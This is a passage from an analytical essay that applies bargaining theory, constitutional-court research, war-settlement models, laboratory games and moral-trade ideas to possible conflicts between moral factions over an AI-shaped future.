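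Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, offers a milder explanation. Politicians who write a constitution don't know whether they will win the elections that follow. A strong court is a form of insurance, because it gives the losers somewhere to challenge the winners. They will want one if their chance of losing, multiplied by the harm a loss would do them, exceeds the harm they expect from a court they don't fully control. Suppose the harm to a party from losing is 0.2 of what is at stake, and the harm from an independent court is 0.1. The party will want the court if its chance of losing is above 50 percent. If it can pick friendly judges, so that the harm from the court is only 0.04, it will want the court if its chance of losing is above 20 percent.

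Ginsburg tested his insurance theory by comparing the design of constitutional courts in eighteen countries, using data from Eastern Europe, with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. If courts are insurance, they should be weakest where one party dominates, because that party expects to govern and doesn't want to be constrained. By contrast, if strong courts existed mainly to reassure small parties, they should be most common in those places, because small parties have most to fear there. Independent and powerful courts were associated with divided or deadlocked politics, as the insurance theory predicts.

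Transitions to democracy elsewhere fit the same pattern. In South Korea, three parties of roughly equal strength created a fairly strong court in 1988, while in Taiwan a single dominant party kept the court weak. Spain and Portugal adopted judicial review quickly in the 1970s, when no single party was in control. In Greece, one party held over 70 percent of the seats, and the new constitution did not include judicial review of legislation. Hirschl accepts the insurance theory for cases like these, where nobody knows who will win power, but thinks it doesn't cover cases where an established elite knows it is losing power.

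This difference matters for moral factions because insurance is an agreement between parties, whereas hegemonic preservation is much closer to forced lock-in. A measure such as the size of the largest party doesn't distinguish between them. A legislature may be divided because no party has ever been strong, or because a once-dominant party is losing power.

*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014) provides the broadest evidence. Ginsburg and Versteeg assembled data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011, and found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of judicial review. They found no general evidence that it results from the spread of ideas or countries copying one another. This is good support for the claim that politicians limit future governments out of self-interest. But the study doesn't count declining elites, some of whom must have lost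 power without trying to entrench anything. Hirschl's four countries can't show how many, because he chose countries where a reform took place.

Entrenchment of this kind also tends not to last. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, cite research showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years. If half of the surviving democracies failed every sixteen years, only about 1 percent would last a century. The failure rate probably falls for those that survive the early years, but an elite that writes its values into a constitution still can't count on keeping them there for long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies ambitious leaders and shocks such as wars as the main threats.

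### Minorities in new states

In 1998 Fearon applied his argument to ethnic minorities in newly independent states. A new government can promise to respect a minority, but the minority will find it much harder to resist once the government has built up an army and a police force. The minority may therefore do best to fight while the state is still weak. His main example was the Serbs of Croatia. After the nationalist Franjo Tudjman won the 1990 elections, the Serbs of the Krajina region faced becoming a minority in a state run by his party.

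De Figueiredo and Weingast's *The Rationality of Fear* explains the violence in Yugoslavia differently, as the result of leaders with a weak hold on power, frightened citizens, and uncertainty about who was causing the trouble. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, told Serbs that Croats were a danger to them. Ordinary Serbs couldn't tell whether this was true, but some of the Croatian government's actions seemed to confirm it, so they came to believe him.

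These accounts suggest different remedies. If the Serbs were mainly misinformed, honest reporting might have calmed them. If the problem was that Croatia could not guarantee how it would treat the Serbs later, they would have needed a lasting veto or an outside protector. Both accounts could be true, since a mistaken belief about Croatian intentions would have mattered much less if the Croatian state had been unable to act on those intentions.

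Most ethnic groups that could have fought in this way never did. Researchers who start from the wars and look for causes will miss these groups, which they would have to study to learn how often a commitment problem turns violent.

### Wars that end in a settlement

If shifting power causes wars, we should also be able to explain how fighting removes the cause. Eliminating one side would remove it, but of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory, according to *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007). In those 67, both sides agreed to stop while they could still fight. It isn't clear why they could trust each other after the war if they couldn't before it.

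Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that fighting destroys some of what makes an attack worthwhile. In their model, a war is a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. A side that attacks while the other holds back has some chance of winning outright. If it fails, the two may still settle because neither wants a long war, so a surprise attack is less risky than it looks.

Suppose two equal factions have 0.9 to divide, each battle destroys 0.1, and a surprise attack wins everything that remains with probability 0.2. Peace gives each side 0.45. If the factions would split the remaining 0.8 evenly right after a failed attack, attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, so they fight. After one battle, 0.8 remains and peace gives each side 0.40. Another attack would leave 0.7, at which point both sides would again be tempted to attack. A failed attack would therefore lead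 to a further battle, reducing the total to 0.6 before any settlement. Attacking is then worth only 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, so they make peace.

Peace is therefore possible only at certain moments, and by then both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large and rapid shift in power causes war only if the sides also can't threaten each other with a long enough fight. Their model deals with surprise attacks, though they think the point extends to other rapid shifts. This offers moral factions little reassurance, because one successful attack on the values of a dominant AI system might end the conflict, so neither side could credibly threaten a long fight.

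How often states fight to prevent their own decline remains disputed, partly because it is hard to measure what leaders expect and how patient they are. Bismarck once said that no government convinced that war was coming would let the enemy choose the moment. He later grew more cautious and described preventive war as "like suicide for fear of death".

### Shifting power in the laboratory

Experimenters avoid the measurement problem by fixing the odds and the future themselves. For *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students play Fearon's model for money. Player A proposed how to divide a prize of 1, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost each of them 0.2 and led to a lottery, whose winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards, so B was the declining side.

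Half of the students played with a 0.3 chance that each round would be followed by another, and half with a 0.7 chance. With a 0.3 chance, B can expect a total of 0.80 from rejecting the first offer, and an immediate offer of about 0.73 is enough to satisfy B. With a 0.7 chance, B can expect about 2.13 from rejecting but only 1.56 from accepting, even if A offers the entire first prize, so B should reject every offer.

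Each student played against eleven others, and then they all repeated the sequence. The results below are from the second time through, when the students had some experience.

| | 0.3 chance of another round | 0.7 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections if everyone follows the model | 0% | 100% |
| Actual rejections, all first offers | 51% | 63% |
| Actual rejections, first offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

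A longer future led to more conflict, as the model predicts. Across all offers, the difference is statistically weak (p = 0.08), and it did not appear the first time through. Among generous offers, the difference is large and much more reliable. Students also offered more when the future mattered more.

But the model predicted the amount of conflict poorly. When it predicted no fighting, the students fought about half the time, partly because A offered only 0.63 on average instead of 0.73. When it predicted that nobody could avoid a fight, more than a third accepted the offer. If real factions behaved like this, many would settle when the model predicts a fight, and others would fight when a slightly better offer would have prevented it.

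Tingley thinks experience brings people closer to the theory. To check, he ran the game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject, but the confidence interval ran from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have had no effect. He also mentions an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, based on a different model, which likewise found that a longer future made outcomes worse.

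The experiment varied the length of the future but kept the size of the shift the same for everyone. It therefore supports the claim that patience makes a commitment problem worse, but it doesn't measure how much conflict the shift itself caused. The players were also strangers dividing a few dollars, and none of them had to give up a moral principle, which people may refuse to do at any price.

### Groups that gave up power

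Some elites have handed over power without a war. Acemoglu and Robinson, whose model of coups Powell drew on, explain the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe as a solution to a commitment problem. When the poor threatened revolution, the rich could promise them a larger share of the country's wealth. But the unrest would soon pass, and the rich would then have no reason to keep that promise. Extending the vote gave the poor the power to secure that share themselves.

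In a simple version, the rich and the poor divide a stake of 1 in each of two periods, and a revolution now would be worth 1.2 to the poor and 0.7 to the rich. If the rich give away everything today and nothing once the unrest is over, the poor get only 1 and revolt. If the rich extend the vote, the poor can count on 0.5 in the second period and need only 0.7 today. The rich then keep 0.8 in total, more than the 0.7 they would get from a revolution. As in Chadefaux's argument, the other side wants power because it can't rely on promises of money.

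This explains why the poor could trust the rich, but the rich also had to believe that the new voters wouldn't take everything. Weingast argues that all successful constitutions reassure powerful groups by limiting the stakes of elections. On this view, a peaceful handover sometimes requires the courts that declining elites create. Mexico's ruling party strengthened the Supreme Court and then accepted defeat. A court that preserves some of the old elite's influence may prevent a coup even if it is unfair to the new majority.

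South Africa's African National Congress was a rising faction in the early 1990s. It could expect to control the next government, and its earlier programme had been socialist. By Ginsburg's reasoning it should have wanted weak courts, but it accepted a bill of rights and judicial review. Hirschl suggests that it may have done so partly to keep investors from taking their money out of the country. If so, the promise was credible because investors, who were outside the bargain, could punish a breach even if they didn't care about the white minority.

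In a civil war, a rebel army that disarms under a peace deal loses its power and usually has only the government's word that the deal will be kept. The political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that a settlement is therefore much more likely to hold if an outside power guarantees both sides' safety while they disarm. Her argument is plausible, but outside powers may prefer to guarantee the agreements that look most likely to last anyway, which would make the guarantees seem more effective than they are.

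### How far the cases carry over to AI

The historical record shows that a commitment problem can lead to war, but it doesn't support a confident estimate of how often one would do so between moral factions. Famous cases of decline and war can make fighting look like the usual response to decline, even when it is rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 declining groups fought, as did 5 out of 1,000 groups whose power was stable. Someone who studied only those 25 wars would find a declining group in 80 percent of them. Decline would have made fighting four times as likely, but 98 percent of the declining groups would have stayed at peace. The true figures are unknown because nobody has a list of all such groups.

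The evidence that losing groups try to entrench their terms is better than the evidence that they fight. It covers many countries over two centuries, and it doesn't depend on knowing what leaders secretly expected. Entrenchment is also possible for factions that, unlike the slave states, can't raise troops. Much like Mexico's ruling party in 1994, an ecologist majority about to lose control of an AI company's board still has legal authority and wants to restrain its successor.

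The stakes could be higher with advanced AI than in the historical cases, which mostly makes the historical record too reassuring. If AI systems enforced the winner's terms indefinitely, defeat would be worse than losing an election, and a successful lock-in would be far more valuable than one that lasts sixteen years. Most of the elites in these studies were also protecting wealth and office within their own lifetimes. Some moral factions care about the far future, which, based on Tingley's results, should make them more likely to fight.

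Advanced AI could also weaken the reasons for restraint. The African National Congress needed investors, and European elites needed workers who might otherwise revolt. A faction whose AI systems did most of the work would need neither, so it would have less reason to share power before a shift or keep its promises after one.

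## Whether moral disagreements can be divided and traded

The examples so far have mostly treated the future as something factions can split, much as states split territory. Splitting suits a faction that wants resources for its own projects. Ecologists who want to fill half the galaxy with forests, for example, may not mind what happens in the other half. Splitting seems to suit a faction poorly if it wants to abolish something everywhere, as the welfarists do.

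Fearon's model can apply to a moral disagreement even if the two sides don't each own a separate share, because it only requires that every step towards one side's favourite outcome makes that side better off and the other worse off. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with wild animals, and the welfarists care about how many animals suffer. A ban on 300 of the planets is then worth 30 percent as much to them as a ban on all of them, and the two sides can bargain over the number. The model fits poorly if the welfarists think a partial ban is worth nothing, or that it would be wrong to agree to one.

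### Stakes with only two outcomes

Fearon mentions abortion as an issue that might not allow compromise, but he isn't fully convinced by the example. His examples of side payments include the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley's interest in buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The sides can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to divide construction contracts.

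Fearon suspects that domestic politics is often the reason states don't use such methods. Two rival princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but this would have broken too many conventions for anyone to propose it. Moral factions may face a worse version of this obstacle, since a leader who suggested alternating between allowing and banning slavery would probably lose most of the movement's support.

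Other scholars think indivisible stakes matter more. In a paper summarised by the Belfer Center, the political scientist Monica Toft argues that indivisible stakes and long time horizons may explain a non-trivial part of the violence since the end of the Cold War. Her example, Russia's two wars in Chechnya, shows how these factors could lead to violence, but not how often they do.

If a ban had to apply everywhere or nowhere, the factions could still use Powell's lottery. With the odds and costs of the one-period example, the lottery is worth 0.70 to the ecologists and 0.30 to the welfarists, compared with 0.65 and 0.25 from a fight. Powell compares it to arbitration, which saves both parties to a contract dispute the cost of a trial. As before, the difficulty is making the result binding.

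Welfarists who lost the draw would have nothing but could still expect 0.25 from a fight, so they would accept the result only if the penalty for breaking their word were at least 0.25. For ecologists who lost, the penalty would have to be at least 0.65. If the two sides could divide the stake, each would get about what it expected from fighting, and no penalty would be needed. An all-or-nothing stake therefore requires much stronger enforcement, even when power isn't shifting.

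Powell also assumes that the factions care only about outcomes. An abolitionist might refuse to let a lottery decide whether torture is allowed, even if the alternative is a fight with the same odds. She may feel that she would share responsibility for the result of a lottery she had agreed to, but not for losing a fight. Better enforcement wouldn't make the lottery acceptable to someone who reasons like this.

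### What trade adds to the cost of fighting

Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something else. In an example from Ord, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then values the two original gifts together as $500 for their own cause, and should agree to the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that cause.

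*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) argues that well-designed trades could turn zero-sum games between groups such as pro-life and pro-choice advocates into positive-sum ones. So far, few people have made such trades. Before the 2012 American election, the website Repledge offered to cancel out donations to Democrats and Republicans and send the money to charity instead. It went offline before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

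Forethought imagines much larger trades. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants to maximise total happiness, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Factions might also agree on a "hybrid good". If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings that are very blissful and very wise.

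If fighting would destroy these gains, both sides have more to lose by fighting. Suppose half of the future's resources are living planets and the other half is barren matter. The ecologists place 80 percent of the total value on the living planets. The welfarists, who in this example also want to create happy digital minds, place 80 percent on the barren matter, which they would turn into computers. If each side takes its favourite half, both get 0.8. A fight at the earlier odds would give the ecologists only 0.65 and the welfarists only 0.25.

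Suppose the ecologists' chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7, and nearly all the value lies in the future. The ecologists will fight unless the welfarists promise them something worth 0.65. The table shows how far the ecologists' chance can fall before the welfarists would rather fight than keep that promise.

| Value each faction places on its favourite half | What each gets from a swap | Largest fall that still allows peace |
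|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gains from trade) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.68 |

In the 80 percent row, the ecologists need about 81 percent of the living planets to reach 0.65. The welfarists keep everything else, which is worth about 0.84 to them, so they would gain by fighting only if their chance of winning were above 0.89. A fall in the ecologists' chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2, which led to a fight in earlier examples, need not lead to one here.

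However, the welfarists could still bargain hard. With a 0.2 chance of winning a later fight, the ecologists would value it at only 0.15, and the welfarists might offer them no more than that. Trade reduces what the welfarists give up by keeping a generous promise, but the ecologists still need some reason to expect generosity. The gains from trade also do less to discourage a fight if the loser would keep enough resources to go on trading, because the gains would then survive it.

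Some moral factions have little to trade. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely between views that value every additional unit of resources equally, because each view will probably have its own very specific idea of how best to use them. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who think worship matters most but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Two factions that both wanted to turn all matter into minds, and disagreed only about what those minds should feel, would be close to the 50 percent row.

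### Factions that mind what their rivals do

The swap worked because neither side minded what the other did with its half. But suppose the welfarists count it as a loss of 0.3 if the ecologists keep wild animals on all the living planets. Once the ecologists' chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, a fight is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.69 to the welfarists, so they would leave the ecologists at most 62 percent of the living planets. That share is worth about 0.50 to the ecologists. They expect 0.65 from fighting now, so they fight.

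Factions can also trade when one objects to a particular feature of the other's project. If the ecologists replaced the animals that suffer most with lifelike robots, as Tomasik suggested, the welfarists' loss might fall to 0.1. The welfarists could then let the ecologists have every living planet and still get 0.7, slightly more than they would get by fighting. The ecologists would accept if they thought the altered planets were at least 81 percent as good as wild ones.

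No such remedy exists if the factions value each other's losses for their own sake. Suppose each counts half of its rival's payoff as a loss to itself. In the one-period example, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.65–0.75 to roughly 0.68–0.72. If each counts all of its rival's payoff as a loss, only a split at exactly 0.70 is as good as a fight for both sides, because the damage a fight does to the rival makes up for the damage to oneself. Trade can't help in that case either, since anything that benefits one side hurts the other equally.

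### How much a promise has to guarantee

Some factions would be content with a small part of the future. The following table assumes that fighting now is worth 0.65 to the ecologists, where getting everything they want is worth 1. Getting part of what they want satisfies them proportionally, unless only the whole counts. The welfarists value every unit equally and will have a 0.8 chance of winning later, so they can credibly promise the ecologists up to 25 percent. Neither side minds what the other does with its share.

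| What the ecologists want | Smallest share that prevents a fight | Can the welfarists credibly promise it? |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 65% | No |
| A tenth of the future | 6.5% | Yes |
| A hundredth of the future | 0.65% | Yes |
| Everything or nothing | The whole | No |

A small guarantee is also easier to enforce. When the present made up 1 percent of what was at stake, ecologists who wanted as much as possible needed a deposit worth 64 times all the resources in use today. If they need only 0.65 percent of the future, a deposit of about two-thirds of today's resources would be enough.

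The promise doesn't have to be as reliable, either. Ecologists who will get the full hundredth they want if the welfarists keep their word, and who expect 0.65 from fighting, can accept a 35 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The earlier limit, for ecologists who wanted as much as possible and had a deal worth 0.7, was about 7 percent. (Logarithmic utility, as in the insurance example, falls between these extremes.)

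Forethought suggests that people who would settle for a modest share today might be much harder to satisfy later. It expects that as people become enormously rich, they will turn to the wants that diminish most slowly, and that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI may lead more of them to value resources without limit.

### Threats and bans

Welfarists who bargain can still be extorted by anyone willing to create suffering. Even a few threats could do great damage if carried out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that 1 percent of all resources goes into making the worst possible things. The future then loses only 2 percentage points of its value if bad things count as much as good ones, but it is worse than nothing overall if they count a hundred times as much.

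Fear of such threats could break up a good deal. Suppose the swap is worth 0.8 to the welfarists and a fight is worth 0.75. If they weigh suffering a hundred times as heavily, carrying out a threat of this size would lower the deal's value to them by about 1. They would then prefer to fight if they expected a fight to remove the danger and saw more than a 5 percent chance that such a threat would be carried out under the deal.

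It can be hard to tell a trade from a threat. Ord worries that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ecologists could similarly announce plans for far more predators than they wanted, then sell the welfarists a reduction. To rule this out, each side needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, confidence about what the other would have done without the deal. Contracts can't provide it, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Existing blackmail laws don't exclude every such threat, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that it may be very difficult to draw an objective line between threats and trades.

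A majority can also prevent trade by banning things that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Forethought compares this to most rich countries' bans on psychedelic drugs. If power is concentrated among a few people, some moral views may have no one to bargain for them. In both cases, the stronger side might have accepted a trade if anyone had been able to offer one.

### Offers that harden opposition

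Side payments meant to make a stake divisible can make people angrier. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. In addition, 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around four-fifths of the refugees said that no benefit to their people could ever justify such a compromise. The researchers called this group moral absolutists.

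Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set of deals shown to settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for peace. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third instead added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

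Material incentives reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts, but increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. Symbolic concessions by the other side instead cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three quarters, and the odds of intense anger among absolutist students by about half.

The symbolic concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would succeed. They seem to have made the deal more morally acceptable without making its promises more credible. A similar gesture might persuade a moral faction to sign an agreement, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem.

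The deals were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by saying that no price was high enough. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with North American students, had found it fairly easy to shift such commitments, and some researchers therefore called them "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues chose people with a real stake in the conflict partly to answer this. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, says (Library of Social Science, 2018) that the team's work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians also shows that material offers can backfire. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying that this happens even with values that weren't originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These results come from the same team, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be.

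Moral trade may avoid some of this anger, because each side gives up something for a moral reason rather than for money. In a 2006 interview quoted by Ginges and colleagues, Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that Israel should first apologise for 1948, and then the two sides could discuss negotiating over the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on surveys and interviews with leaders, suggests that changing how the parties frame such issues can help make a settlement possible. Ord mentions a currency that people could exchange only for moral services, which might make them less uneasy about trading sacred values for ordinary ones. But it would not reassure an absolutist who objected to the trade itself.

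### Whether conviction makes a promise stronger

People who refuse to compromise their principles for gain might also be more likely to keep their promises. Ord thinks a rigid belief that lying and breaking promises are wrong could help moral trade, because others could see that the believer would carry out their side of a deal. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, are harder to trust. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, it would be wrong to carry out a deal that nobody can enforce when no reputation is at stake. Consequentialist welfarists who gained a decisive advantage might therefore feel obliged to break their promise to the ecologists for the animals' sake.

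Other welfarists might do the same despite believing in a duty to keep promises. Many people think this duty gives way when enough lives are at stake, and a galaxy of suffering animals could easily seem like enough. Some also think a promise to permit a terrible wrong was never binding. The Republicans who hated the Corwin Amendment might not have felt bound to protect slavery even if the states had ratified it.

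A faction's idea of duty also affects how much it wants. Someone who mainly wants to avoid harming animals herself has less reason to control what others do. Ord points out that such a person may see less value in moral trade, though presumably still some. She may need little more from a bargain than the freedom not to take part in the harm, but she may also refuse any agreement that would make her a party to it.

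The ecologists can't easily tell whether the welfarists' leaders are strict about promises or only appear to be. Suppose the ecologists are 90 percent sure that the leaders would keep their word whatever they could gain by breaking it, and that nobody will replace them or change their minds. The remaining 10 percent doubt is too much for ecologists who want as much of the future as possible, because they can tolerate only about 7 percent. Ecologists who want only a hundredth of the future could accept it, because they can tolerate up to 35 percent.

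Consequentialists can reduce some of this distrust by letting others hold them to their promises. They have no objection in principle to deposits, outside inspectors or an AI enforcer, and Ord concludes that they depend on such mechanisms more than other people do. If the welfarists will certainly want to break an unenforced promise later, they have good reason to help build an enforcer now, when the ecologists can still refuse to deal with them.
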